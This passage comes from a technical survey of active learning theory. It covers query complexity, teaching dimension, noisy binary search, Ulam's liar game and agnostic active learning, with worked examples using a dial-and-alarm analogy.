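If the learner does not have to verify its answer, active learning always has some advantage. Hanneke proves that every class of finite VC dimension has an active learner whose label count grows more slowly than 1/ε for every fixed target and distribution. CAL does not achieve this, since it requests every label when the alarm never sounds. After a run of silent results, Hanneke's method compares two untested inputs that have a silent example between them. No surviving interval contains both, so if the second sounded, the first would have to be silent. The method repeats this comparison with many second inputs, takes a vote, and records the first input as silent without testing it. This is a mistake if the target is a short interval around that input, but for any fixed target such mistakes disappear as the number of labels grows.

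Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues worked out every rate that is possible when the system stays fixed (*Universal Rates for Active Learning*, 2024). A *universal* guarantee holds for every system in the class, but its constants may depend on the system. A *uniform* guarantee uses the same constants for all of them. The table shows how fast the error falls as the number of labels n grows.

| Hypothesis class | Passive, universal | Active, universal | Active, uniform |
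|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the integers | exponentially | faster than any chosen rate | exponentially |
| Thresholds on the real line | as 1/n | exponentially | exponentially |
| Intervals on the real line | as 1/n | exponentially | about as 1/n |
| Halfspaces in two or more dimensions | as 1/n | slightly faster than 1/n | about as 1/n |
| All possible classifiers | arbitrarily slowly | arbitrarily slowly | no guarantee |

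Intervals improve the most, because once the learner has one sounding example, only two threshold problems remain, with a combined star number of 4. Halfspaces improve very little, because a larger star may still be possible whatever labels the learner has seen. Hanneke and colleagues call an endless sequence of larger and larger stars an infinite star tree, and they prove that a class with one cannot have an exponential rate. For any rate that falls even slightly faster than 1/n, there is a fixed system on which the learner cannot beat that rate.

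These results cover learners that decide in advance how many unlabelled examples to collect, however large that number is. It is an open question whether the same four rates hold for learners that know the distribution of inputs.

### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests on single features, such as whether a patient's age is at least 50, and each answer determines the next test. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, give the first explicit bound on the disagreement coefficient of decision trees. For trees of height at most h and a dataset of n points, θ is at most of order (ln n)^h. They combine this bound with a new algorithm. For a fixed height, number of features and accuracy, the number of labels it needs grows only as a power of ln n. If some tree fits the data perfectly, the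 algorithm labels the whole dataset correctly with high probability, and it also works when no tree fits perfectly.

The bound on θ requires that no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and that the data points fill a regular grid. Both conditions prevent hidden intervals. If a path may test one feature twice, it can test whether the value is at least 7 and then whether it is at most 7, which isolates a thin slice of the data and makes θ at least of order n^(1/k) for data with k features. If the points lie along a diagonal instead of filling a grid, tests on two different features can isolate any single point, and θ grows in proportion to n. The grid condition can be relaxed to let some points have up to λ times the weight of others, which raises θ by a factor of at most λ².

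Even under these conditions, the guarantee is weak for datasets of ordinary size. The leading term in the label bound is (ln n)^(2h+2). For trees of height 2 and a million data points, this is about 7 million, which is more than the number of points. The term drops below n only at around 24 million points, before counting the other factors in the bound. The bound may overstate the number of labels needed, since Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found that their algorithm for a single threshold worked on 10 million points with much smaller constants than the proof requires. They did not report such a test for deeper trees.

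## Does it help to construct any test one likes?

A learner who can make membership queries does better than a pool-based learner if the inputs she constructs split the remaining hypotheses more evenly than natural inputs do.

### Exact learning

The oldest results concern exact learning, in which the learner must identify the true hypothesis without error. Suppose a lock opens for exactly one string of n binary digits. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proves that a learner may need 2^n − 1 tries to identify that string, which is 1,048,575 for 20 digits. In her proof, an adversary answers "no" for as long as at least two strings remain untested. The learner can construct any input, but none is a good test because each "no" rules out only one string.

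Angluin also studied *equivalence queries*. The learner proposes a complete hypothesis and is told either that the hypothesis is right or that it fails on a particular input, called a counterexample. If the learner is allowed to propose that no string opens the lock, the counterexample must be the password.

Membership and equivalence queries are most useful together. Suppose an alarm has 20 switches and sounds whenever all the switches in any one of five unknown groups are on. A counterexample is a setting that sounds the alarm although the learner's hypothesis predicts silence. Starting from that setting, she turns the switches off one at a time, leaving each one off if the alarm still sounds, until only the switches of one complete group are on. By Angluin's bound, 100 membership queries and 6 equivalence queries are enough, although there are 2^20 settings. Without counterexamples, when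 equivalence queries return only yes or no, a system with 40 switches and 21 groups can require 1,048,575 queries.

Angluin's best-known result, from 1987, concerns finite automata. These machines read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept or reject the string according to the state they end in. The learner can use membership queries to show that two strings lead to different states, if adding the same ending to both makes the machine accept one and reject the other. Each counterexample reveals at least one state the learner had missed. The number of queries therefore grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

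Angluin (1990) explains in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that neither membership queries nor equivalence queries are enough by themselves. An automaton with 22 states can accept only a single 20-digit password, so a learner using membership queries alone may have to try over a million strings. With equivalence queries alone, a badly chosen counterexample may rule out only a tiny fraction of the remaining automata.

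Experiments cannot answer equivalence queries, but Angluin shows that random labelled examples can replace these queries if an approximate answer is good enough. Checking hypotheses this way takes on the order of 1/ε labels, as in passive learning, no matter how few membership queries the learner makes.

### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, ask how many labelled examples a teacher who knows the correct hypothesis must show to identify it. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the fewest examples that suffice for its hardest-to-teach hypothesis. A learner needs at least this many tests in the worst case, because her results must also single out the correct hypothesis.

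For thresholds on the dial, the teaching dimension is 2, because the teacher shows the last setting that is silent and the first that sounds. For a lock with N possible passwords, the teaching dimension is 1, although finding the password without a teacher can take N − 1 tries.

The *extended teaching dimension* (ETD) closes much of this gap by including patterns of results that no hypothesis predicts. It is the largest number of tests needed, across all conceivable patterns, before at most one hypothesis still agrees with the pattern. For the lock, the pattern in which every string fails needs N − 1 tests, so the ETD is N − 1.

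Moshkov and Hegedűs proved that the ETD bounds the number of membership queries from both sides. Bshouty and Makhoul (2018), in *On Polynomial Time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree*, give the bounds for N hypotheses and an ETD of at least 2:

max(ETD, log2 N) ≤ number of tests ≤ 2 × ETD × log2 N / log2 ETD.

The lower bound holds because an adversary can answer according to the hardest pattern. A slightly weaker upper bound has a short proof. For every input, the learner works out which result most of the remaining hypotheses predict. The learner then runs a set of at most ETD tests, chosen so that no more than one hypothesis agrees with this majority pattern on all of them. If all the results match the pattern, the search is over. Any result that differs rules out at least half of the hypotheses. The learner therefore needs at most ETD × log2 N tests. On the dial, where the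 ETD is 2, this bound is 40 tests, while the true minimum is 20.

Hellerstein and colleagues, and independently Hegedűs, found the corresponding condition for membership and equivalence queries together. Polynomially many queries are enough exactly when, for every pattern that no hypothesis predicts, polynomially many inputs are enough to prove that no hypothesis predicts it.

Researchers still use the ETD. In *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) study points divided into groups by a small, fixed number of non-overlapping boxes. They use the ETD to show that a refined halving method can label m points in k dimensions with about k log m / log k tests. CAL can need about k log(m/k) tests.

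### Testing outside the data

Halfspaces show how much constructed inputs can help. Suppose 1,000 points lie evenly spaced on a circle inside a square, and a straight line separates the part of the square where the system is silent from the part where it sounds. The points form a star, as they would on any convex curve, so a pool learner may have to test nearly all of them and can need on the order of 1/ε labels.

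A learner who can test anywhere in the square starts with its four corners. If the line cuts off any part of the square, it cuts off at least one corner, so she finds the smaller side with these four tests. Along each edge that the line crosses, the result switches once, as on the dial, so she can find the crossing by binary search. The two crossings determine the line. About 17 tests on each of these edges leave only a few points in doubt, so she can label all 1,000 points with about 40 tests.

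If the points are crowded together, even a precise estimate of the line may not show which side many of them are on. Wang and Dughmi give a method for the plane that works however the points lie. The learner picks a centre such that every half-plane containing it also contains at least a third of the points. She then tests up to seven inputs around it. If several inputs are on the same side of the line, everything between them is on that side too, which is enough to label at least a twelfth of the points. Repeating the procedure labels a million points with about 1,100 tests. For an error of ε, the learner needs on the order of log(1/ε) tests. *Point Location and Active Learning* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) proves nearly optimal bounds of this kind for any number of dimensions.

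Constructing inputs does not help a learner find an interval hidden on a dial. Even a learner who can choose any setting needs on the order of 1/ε tests, because the region where the dial sounds does not widen anywhere, unlike the region beyond a line.

Prior knowledge can sometimes replace constructed inputs. If the boundary has one of D known orientations, a learner that can test only points from a given pool of m can label them all with on the order of D + log m tests, according to *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025).

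### Which classes benefit?

Nobody has found a property that determines which hypothesis classes allow an exponential saving with constructed inputs. The star number determines this for pools, but it is infinite for halfspaces in the plane, even though they are easy to learn with constructed inputs. Wang and Dughmi therefore considered a version of the extended teaching dimension in which the teacher may use any input. This dimension is at most 8 for halfspaces in the plane and unbounded for intervals, which matches the known results.

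They then found a class for which this measure fails. Each hypothesis is a curve with a level baseline and one triangular bump, and inputs below the curve are positive. Every curve has a different baseline height, so a teacher can identify it with two inputs, one just above the baseline and one just below, but a learner does not know which height to check. The bump has b possible positions, and the b × 2^b curves cycle through them repeatedly as the baseline rises. Testing the positions one by one takes about b tests, and finding the height by binary search takes log2(b × 2^b), which is slightly more than b. Wang and Dughmi prove that combining the two methods still takes a number of tests proportional to b. If the inputs are concentrated at the b possible peaks, choosing the wrong peak causes an error of at least 1/b, so the number of tests grows as 1/ε.

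Wang and Dughmi conjecture that an infinite class allows an exponential saving exactly when some fixed number of tests, chosen in advance, can always halve the remaining ways of labelling any finite set of inputs. They prove that this condition is sufficient, but they prove that it is necessary only for classes where an adaptive learner can label any m inputs with at most log2 m + c tests, for some constant c.

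Some finite classes give reason for doubt. Suppose there are 20 trees with 2^20 leaves each, and exactly one leaf is special. Finding the right tree takes 20 tests, and reading off the binary digits of the leaf's number takes another 20, which makes 40 in total. But ruling out the first half of the candidates takes at least 10 tests, and this number grows with the size of the problem. It is unknown whether an infinite class can behave this way. The conjecture covers only the realizable setting.

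### Replacing constructed inputs with a large pool

A pool learner can imitate a constructed test if her pool contains an input close to the one she wants. Sharma works out when this is good enough for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. Only an input's direction from the origin matters there, and the opposite direction is equally useful because it has the opposite label. There are two conditions on the distribution of inputs:

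- No flat boundary through the origin contains a positive share of the inputs.
- Every cone of directions, however narrow, contains a positive share of the inputs when combined with its mirror image.

Under these conditions, a pool learner in k dimensions needs at most on the order of k log³ k × log(k/(εδ)) labels, whatever the distribution. The first condition makes it unlikely that a random input lies very close to the true boundary. The learner can then use unlabelled examples to estimate how close a substitute must be. The second condition ensures that a large enough pool contains a substitute that close. If either condition fails, there are distributions for which a pool learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels even with an unlimited pool, while a learner using membership queries needs only about log(1/ε).

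The number of unlabelled examples that Sharma's method needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. In three or more dimensions, no pool size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution that meets the conditions. Whatever the size, the learner still needs on the order of 1/ε labels for at least one of these distributions.

In *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025), Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma study boundaries in k dimensions that need not pass through the origin. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in every direction. Let p be the share of inputs on the smaller side of the boundary. With a pool of m examples, the learner needs at least about k/(p log m) labels to reduce the error to p/2, ignoring other logarithmic factors. In 100 dimensions with p = 1%, k/p is 10,000. Squaring the pool size only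 halves the bound, so a substantial improvement over passive learning requires a pool that grows exponentially with some power of k.

The learner needs about 1/p tests to find her first input on the smaller side. In high dimensions, almost all pairs of inputs in the pool are nearly at right angles, so this input barely helps her find the next one. She has to repeat the search until she has roughly k such inputs, whose average indicates the direction of the boundary.

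With membership queries, the search takes only about 1/p tests in total, or 1/ε if that is smaller. The rest of the task takes about k times a power of log(1/ε) tests. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove this in the agnostic setting, where their method's error is at most ε plus a constant multiple of ν, the best-in-class error.

If the system is exactly a halfspace, the learner can shorten even the first search by testing inputs extremely far from the origin. But almost all Gaussian inputs in k dimensions lie about √k from the origin, so a system could match a halfspace on nearly all of them and still behave quite differently further out. Tests far from the data are therefore useful only if the hypothesis class also describes the system there.

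### Questions that someone can answer

Some inputs are impossible to construct, and others have no meaningful label. Angluin noted in 1988 that a program learning to recognize tumours might be unable to produce an X-ray image with the features its query required. In 1992, Baum and Lang reported on a learning program that constructed images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images showed no recognizable character.

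One alternative is to ask richer questions about natural examples. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) let the learner ask which of two examples is closer to the boundary. In a restaurant recommendation system, for example, the learner might ask which of two restaurants a customer liked more. For points in the plane, the learner draws 30 random examples in each round and asks at most 60 label and comparison questions about them. Each round has at least an even chance of determining the labels of half the remaining points, so a million points take about 2,400 questions on average.

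In three or more dimensions, comparisons may not help at all. Kane and colleagues construct sets of points that every relevant hypothesis ranks in the same order of distance from the boundary, so the learner again has to test nearly every point. Comparisons do reduce the number of tests if the points keep a minimum distance from the boundary or have short descriptions. For example, if a halfspace classifies the 2^20 settings of 20 switches, labelling them all takes on the order of 20² = 400 questions with comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, but up to 1,048,576 without comparisons.

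Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024), in *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, use *region queries*, which ask whether all the examples in a region have a given label. For points in the plane, two lines can divide the examples into four roughly equal groups. A straight boundary between the labels can cross at most three of these groups, so all the examples in at least one group have the same label. Eight questions, one for each label in each group, are enough to find such a group and label about a quarter of the examples. Repeating this labels a million examples with about 400 questions. For any class of VC dimension d, on the order of d log m region queries can label m examples. The learner can choose the regions from a family of VC dimension at most 6d, fixed before it sees the examples.

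Region queries also make the hidden interval easy to find. If it is one of 50 stretches, the learner can ask whether the alarm is silent throughout the first 25 and keep halving, which takes at most 6 questions. But someone has to be able to answer these questions, and a person listening at the dial would have to try the stretches one by one to do so.

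## How many extra experiments do random errors cost?

An alarm that gives the wrong answer one time in ten behaves like a noisy telegraph line. Information theorists call such a line a *binary symmetric channel*. It carries one binary digit at a time and flips each digit with the same probability p, independently of the others. Its *channel capacity*, the most information that one received digit can carry on average, is

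I(p) = 1 − h(p), where h(p) = p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p)).

Here h(p) is the entropy of the errors. For the alarm, I(p) is again 0.53 bits per test. At p = 0.5, each result is as likely to be wrong as right, so the capacity is zero.

*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) explains why searching with noisy answers is a communication problem. The hidden threshold is the message, and each test is one use of the channel. The experimenter sees every result before choosing the next test, which corresponds to a sender learning what the receiver heard, an arrangement called *feedback*. Horstein devised a method for sending messages with feedback in 1963, and Burnashev and Zigangirov adapted it to searching a list in 1974.

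### Searching by probability

Ordinary binary search works badly with this alarm because one false answer discards the half of the dial that contains the threshold, and all later tests are in the wrong half. The search succeeds only if all 20 answers are correct, which happens just 12% of the time.

Horstein's method never discards a position. Applied to the dial, it works as follows:

1. Give every position the same probability of being the threshold.
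2. Test at the median, the point with half of the total probability on each side.
3. Multiply the probability of each position that agrees with the result by 1 − p, and of each position that disagrees by p. Then rescale so that the total is 1 again.
4. Repeat until one position has a probability of about 1 − δ.

Suppose the first test, in the middle of the dial, sets off the alarm. The lower half now has 90% of the probability, and the median moves to 28% of the way along the dial. If the first result was wrong, the alarm will stay silent in most of the next tests. After silent results at 28%, 40% and 47%, the median is at 57%, in the upper half, which binary search would have ruled out after the first test.

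The pure median rule is hard to analyse, so Burnashev and Zigangirov changed it slightly. Their method tests one of the two settings on either side of the median and chooses between them at random, with carefully calculated odds. Wang and colleagues give an English version of the proof that it needs at most

(log2 n + log2(1/δ) + log2((1 − p)/p)) / I(p)

tests on average for n positions. For the dial with p = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is 56.

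Proofs about such methods are easy to get wrong. In *Noisy searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) found flaws in an influential 2008 analysis by Ben-Or and Hassidim. The analysis treated the results from one stretch of the list as independent, although earlier results determine which tests fall in that stretch. *Noisy searching* gives a corrected method that also works when some positions are more likely than others. The entropy of the unknown then replaces log2 n, as it does without noise.

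### Finding the place and confirming it

Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, proved upper and lower bounds that match up to a factor approaching 1 as n grows. The average number of comparisons is

(1 − δ) log2 n / I(p) + 2 log2(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log2((1 − p)/p)).

The first part is the number of tests needed to find the place. The experimenter needs log2 n bits and gets at most I(p) from each test. The factor 1 − δ appears because an experimenter who is allowed to fail 1% of the time can give up without testing on nearly 1% of occasions. For the dial, this part is 19.8/0.531, or 37.3 tests.

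The second part is the number of tests needed to confirm the threshold. To be sure that it is at 500, she must establish that the alarm sounds at 500 and is silent at 499. Each test at one of these settings adds (1 − 2p) log2((1 − p)/p) bits of evidence on average, which is the KL divergence between an alarm that mostly sounds and one that is mostly silent. For p = 0.1, this is 2.54 bits. She needs log2(100) = 6.6 bits at each setting, so confirming both takes 5.2 tests.

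The total is about 43 comparisons, against 20 without noise. This counts only the leading terms, which are accurate for very large n. For a dial of this size, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 35 comparisons on average, and Burnashev and Zigangirov's method guarantees 56.

A more obvious approach is to run ordinary binary search and repeat each comparison until the answer is nearly certain. If she repeats a comparison until one answer has come up four more times than the other, she needs 5 tests on average and is wrong about once in 6,600 comparisons. Twenty comparisons then take about 100 tests. Many of these tests are unnecessary, because later results would have exposed an early mistake.

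Sorting n items also takes comparisons both to find the order and to confirm it, and the two amounts add. Even checking that a list is in order requires a reliable comparison of every neighbouring pair. Gu and Xu prove that sorting takes about 2.28 n log2 n comparisons when each comparison is wrong with probability p = 0.1. The best earlier lower and upper bounds were 1.88 n log2 n and 6.21 n log2 n.

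The table applies their search formula to the dial, with δ = 0.01.

| Error rate p | Bits per test | Tests for 2^20 settings | Extra tests if the dial doubles in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 24 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 43 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 122 | 5.2 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 795 | 34 |
| 49% | 0.00029 | about 80,000 | about 3,400 |

At any fixed error rate p below one half, the number of experiments still grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings, so the exponential saving remains. But the constant multiplying the logarithm can be very large, because it grows as 1/(½ − p)² as p approaches one half.

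### What feedback is worth

Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback does not raise the capacity of a *memoryless* channel, meaning one where the chance of an error does not depend on earlier uses. The reason is the same as for adaptive experiments in general.

An experimenter who may ask any yes/no question therefore gains little from seeing the answers as they come in. She can take all her questions from an error-correcting code in advance, and when n is large she needs only slightly more than log2 n / I(p) of them. On the dial, feedback reduces the number of questions exponentially only because she is restricted to comparisons, and the same is true without noise.

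Feedback does make high confidence cheaper. Burnashev showed in 1976 that a sender with feedback, who may also vary the length of the transmission, needs on average about

log2 n / I(p) + log2(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log2((1 − p)/p))

uses of the channel. This is nearly Gu and Xu's formula. The factor of 2 is missing because someone who can ask "is it exactly 500?" has one thing to confirm instead of two.

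With p = 0.1, each tenfold reduction in δ adds 1.3 confirming questions. It would add about 4.5 if the experimenter had to fix the number of repetitions in advance and take a majority vote. Feedback reduces the number because she can stop as soon as the answers agree strongly enough, and asks extra questions only when they conflict. For the dial, reducing the failure probability from 1% to one in a million raises the count from 43 to 53.

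Shannon's result assumes that the error rate is the same for every question. *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem* (Zhou and Hero, 2020) studies sensors that make more errors when they search a larger region. Suppose the error probability is 0.4 times the share of the area searched. A plan fixed in advance has to keep asking about large regions, because a small one would almost never contain the target. If each question covers half the area, 20% of the answers are wrong. An adaptive searcher who has narrowed the target down to 1% of the area can ask about half of that, with only a 0.2% chance of a wrong answer.

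### When results near the threshold approach a coin toss

Many instruments are least reliable near the threshold, where the experimenter most needs them. For example, if the dial slips a little each time she sets it, the alarm's probability of sounding rises smoothly through 50% at the threshold instead of jumping from 10% to 90%.

Suppose this probability is 50% at the threshold and rises by one percentage point for every 1% of the dial above it, and falls at the same rate below it. To decide which side of the threshold a setting is on, with a 5% chance of error, she needs about 33 tests if the setting is 10% of the dial away and about 3,300 if it is 1% away. Binary search moves towards the threshold, so its tests become less and less informative.

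Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, calculate how many extra experiments this requires. They assume that at distance r from the threshold, the probability of sounding differs from one half by about r^(κ−1). If κ (kappa) is 1, the probability jumps at the threshold. If κ is 2, it crosses one half in a straight line, as in the example, and larger values make the crossing flatter. They consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice, because errors in measuring the input smooth out any jump.

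Since results are random, even the true threshold mispredicts some of them. The quantity of interest is the *excess error*, the additional share of mispredictions that comes from putting the threshold in the wrong place. The rates follow from a short calculation:

- A test at distance r provides evidence in proportion to r^(2κ−2), so n tests can locate the threshold to within about r when n × r^(2κ−2) is about 1.
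- A threshold misplaced by r causes an excess error of about r^κ, because results in the gap are nearly coin tosses and either prediction does almost equally well.
- The excess error of an active learner therefore falls as n^(−κ/(2κ−2)).
- A passive learner has only about n × r examples within distance r, so its excess error falls as n^(−κ/(2κ−1)).

Castro and Nowak prove that no method can beat these rates by more than a constant factor, and that an active learner can reach its rate up to a logarithmic factor. For κ = 2, the excess error falls as 1/n with active learning and as n^(−2/3) with passive learning. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess error of one in 10,000 takes about 10,000 active tests or a million passive ones. For κ = 3, it takes about 220,000 active tests or 4.6 million passive ones. The saving is exponential only for κ = 1, and as κ increases, both rates approach 1/√n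 and the advantage of active learning disappears.

The number of tests again grows with the logarithm of the number of settings if the experimenter accepts a setting where the probability is close enough to one half. Toxicologists face this problem when they look for the dose that kills half of a population. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, consider a search among n settings for any place where the probability comes within ε of a target. For a target of one half and small ε, the leading term is about 0.35 log2 n / ε² tests. With 2^20 doses and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 700 tests, and doubling the number of doses adds only about 35. The count still grows as 1/ε², so each further decimal digit of precision in the probability multiplies it by 100.

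Constant factors matter here too. Karp and Kleinberg posed this version of the problem in 2007 and gave two algorithms whose number of tests grows more slowly with n than that of binary search with repeated comparisons. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of the two needs fewer tests than repeated binary search only when n has about a hundred billion digits. In an experiment with a billion positions and ε = 0.1, repeated binary search used 2.3 times as many tests as Gretta and Price's own algorithm.

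### An opponent who lies

Random errors are spread over all the tests, whereas an opponent can place false answers where they do the most damage. Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam independently proposed a game with such an opponent. In Ulam's version, one player thinks of a number from one to a million, and the other has to find it with yes/no questions. The first player may lie once. Pelc proved that the questioner needs 25 questions.

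*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2008) gives a short proof. With q questions, each number can produce q + 1 series of answers, one without a lie and one for each place where the lie could be. All these series must be different, so a million times (q + 1) can be at most 2^q. With 24 questions, a million numbers would require 25 million different series, but only 16.8 million exist. With 25 questions, they would require 26 million, and 33.6 million exist.

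To win in 25 questions, the questioner first asks for the 20 binary digits of the number. One candidate then fits every answer, and at most 20 others fit all but one. She next asks whether the number is in a group containing the candidate that fits every answer and 11 of the others. If the answer is no, at most 16 candidates remain. Each of them implies that the lie has already been told, so the remaining answers must be true and four halving questions finish the search. If the answer is yes, the candidates outside the group contradict two answers and drop out. She then asks about the candidate that still fits every answer and four of the remaining 11, and continues in the same way.

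She could also choose all 25 questions in advance by adding five questions about whether certain groups of digits contain an odd number of 1s. If one answer is a lie, the pattern of failed checks shows which one. Ivan Niven published a solution of this type in 1988, and according to Krieger it needs at most one more question than the best adaptive strategy.

If the number of lies can grow with the number of questions, the rules of the game determine how many lies the questioner can tolerate. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, found the largest fraction of lies at which she can still be certain of the answer:

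- just under 1/2, if the limit applies at every point in the game;
- just under 1/3, if it applies only to the total at the end;
- about 1/4, if the liar sees all the questions before answering any.

Below the threshold, a number of questions proportional to log n is enough, but above it no number is enough once there are more than a few candidates.

A game with 30 questions and 10 lies shows why the second limit is 1/3. Suppose there are three candidates. Any question puts at least two of them on the same side, so the liar can always give an answer that contradicts at most one. If one candidate reaches 11 contradictions and drops out, the other 19 questions can produce at most 19 contradictions for the remaining two. The liar can divide these so that neither candidate gets more than 10, which leaves both possible at the end.

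A liar who sees the whole list of questions before answering can use a simpler trick. If there are many candidates, some two of them have different true answers to at most about half of the questions. The liar answers half of the questions on which these two differ in favour of one, and the other half in favour of the other. Whichever of the two is the real number, at most about a quarter of all the answers are false.

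Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (2004), in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*, prove that an adaptive questioner who can only make comparisons, as on the dial, can tolerate any fraction of lies below 1/3. With 10% lies and 2^20 settings, their bound is 327 comparisons. But if she has to fix the comparisons in advance, 10% lies can stop her from identifying the threshold on any dial with more than 10 settings, however many comparisons she makes. Two neighbouring thresholds can be told apart only by comparisons at one setting, such as 500, and on a large dial these make up a small part of the plan. The liar can answer half of them falsely and stay well within the limit. Random errors are not concentrated on one setting like this, so a long enough fixed plan overcomes them.

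### Errors that persist on repetition

All the methods for random errors rely on the errors being independent from test to test. Suppose instead that the alarm is wired wrongly at a random 10% of settings and gives the same false answer there every time. Repeating a test then gives no new information. If the threshold is equally likely to be 500 or 501, the experimenter will pick the wrong one 10% of the time even after testing every setting on the dial, because only the result at setting 500 differs between the two cases.

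She can still find the approximate position by testing neighbouring settings instead of repeating the same one. Thresholds of 500 and 521 predict different results at 21 settings, and the chance that a majority of those results are wrong is less than two in a million. Similarly, a list can still be sorted approximately when repeating comparisons doesn't help. Gu and Xu cite proofs that no method can reliably put a long list in exactly the right order under these conditions. But for error rates below 1/16, about n log n steps are enough to place every item in a list of n within roughly log n places of its correct position.

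Testing neighbours works only if their errors are independent. If a single fault silences the alarm over a long stretch above the threshold, neighbouring results are all wrong, and more tests only confirm a pattern that no threshold can produce.

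## What can be saved when no hypothesis is exactly right?

Suppose the inputs lie evenly along the dial, the alarm sounds from the 50% mark upward, and a fault silences it between 70% and 73%. The best threshold is at 50%, and the best-in-class error ν is 3%.

CAL discards a hypothesis after a single contradiction, so a silent result at 71% rules out every threshold up to 71%, including the best one. All the surviving thresholds predict silence below 71%, so CAL never requests another label there. It ends up with a threshold of 73%, which is wrong on 20% of inputs, and further labels do not correct the mistake. This happens whenever an example from the faulty stretch arrives before any example between 50% and 70%, which has a probability of 3/23, or 13%.

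An agnostic learner, which must achieve an error of at most ν + ε whatever system produced the labels, therefore has to compare the hypotheses' error rates instead of looking for contradictions.

### Why the exponential saving disappears

Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that no agnostic learner is guaranteed an exponential saving. He proved this by treating labelling as the problem of telling two biased coins apart.

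Suppose the learner already knows the results on 89% of inputs. On the other 11%, each label is a separate toss of the same coin, which comes up "sound" either 54.5% or 45.5% of the time. The class contains two hypotheses, one predicting "sound" throughout this region and the other "silent". The better one errs on 5% of all inputs (45.5% of the region), and the other on 6%. To do better than 6%, the learner must find out which coin she has. By the change-of-measure bound, this takes at least 160 tests on average if she may be wrong about the coin 5% of the time.

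Suppose ν is still 5% but the wrong choice raises the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The coin then comes up "sound" 50.5% or 49.5% of the time, and the minimum is about 13,500 tests. In general, the coin differs from a fair one by about ε/(4ν), and the number of tosses needed grows as the inverse square of this difference. Any learner therefore needs on the order of (ν/ε)² labels.

Richer classes need more. Divide the noisy region into d equal parts, give each part its own coin, and let the class contain every combination of predictions. This class has VC dimension d. Tests in one part reveal nothing about the others, and the learner has to get most of them right, so the lower bound becomes

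d × ν²/ε², up to a constant factor.

If ε is as large as ν, the bound is only of order d, which does not rule out an exponential saving. The bound starts to matter when the learner must get much closer to the best hypothesis than that hypothesis is to the truth.

Active learning still saves labels in the coin example. A passive learner has to identify the same coin, but only 11% of her random examples fall in the noisy region. She needs about 1,450 labels where the active learner needs 160, and about 134,000 where the active learner needs 13,500. The saving hardly changes as ε shrinks, from a factor of 9 in the first case to 10 in the second.

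### The A² algorithm

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford devised the first general method for this setting and published it in 2006 in *Agnostic Active Learning*. They called it A², for "agnostic active". It works as follows:

1. Find the inputs on which the surviving hypotheses disagree.
2. Label random examples from this region, and use them to calculate a range that very probably contains each hypothesis's error rate.
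3. Discard a hypothesis only if the bottom of its range is above the top of another's.
4. Repeat with the smaller region of disagreement until the ranges are narrow enough.

The surviving hypotheses all make the same errors outside the region of disagreement, so labels from there would not help to compare them. On the faulty dial, a silent result at 71% counts as one error against each threshold up to 71%, but many sounding results between 50% and 70% outweigh it. Once every threshold above 70% has been ruled out, the fault lies outside the region of disagreement and requires no more labels.

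According to Wiener and colleagues, the original A² paper proved an exponential saving only at low accuracy, for thresholds and for separators through the origin when the data are uniformly distributed on a sphere. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) adds that the error of A² never falls significantly more slowly than that of passive learning.

For more than a decade, the general upper bounds carried the disagreement coefficient θ. A typical one, leaving out logarithmic factors, was

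θ × d × (ν²/ε² + log(1/ε)).

The two factors of ν in ν² come from separate effects. A passive learner needs about dν/ε² labels, because an error rate near ν, measured on n examples, varies by chance by about √(ν/n), which must be smaller than ε. An active learner needs labels only where the surviving hypotheses disagree. Two hypotheses with error rates near ν can differ on at most a fraction of about 2ν of the inputs, since one of them is wrong wherever they differ. For all the survivors together, the region of disagreement covers at most a fraction of about 2θν of the inputs.

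This saves little if the region covers nearly all inputs. On the sphere in 100 dimensions, the separators that differ from the best one on up to 10% of inputs together disagree on more than 99% of inputs. With ν = 5%, A² might have to label almost every example. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) gives a method that never needs more labels than these bounds, apart from logarithmic factors, and sometimes needs far fewer. But nobody had shown that active learning helps for every class.

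### A saving for every class

*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) settled the question by removing θ from the leading term, the part of the count that dominates as ε shrinks. For every class of finite VC dimension, the leading term is of order dν²/ε², which matches the lower bound. Passive learning needs order dν/ε², so active learning reduces the leading term by a factor of order 1/ν. The table leaves out constant factors and smaller terms.

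| Best-in-class error ν | Allowed excess ε | Passive labels | Active labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 500d | 25d |
| 5% | 0.1% | 50,000d | 2,500d |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10,000d | 100d |
| 20% | 0.1% | 200,000d | 40,000d |

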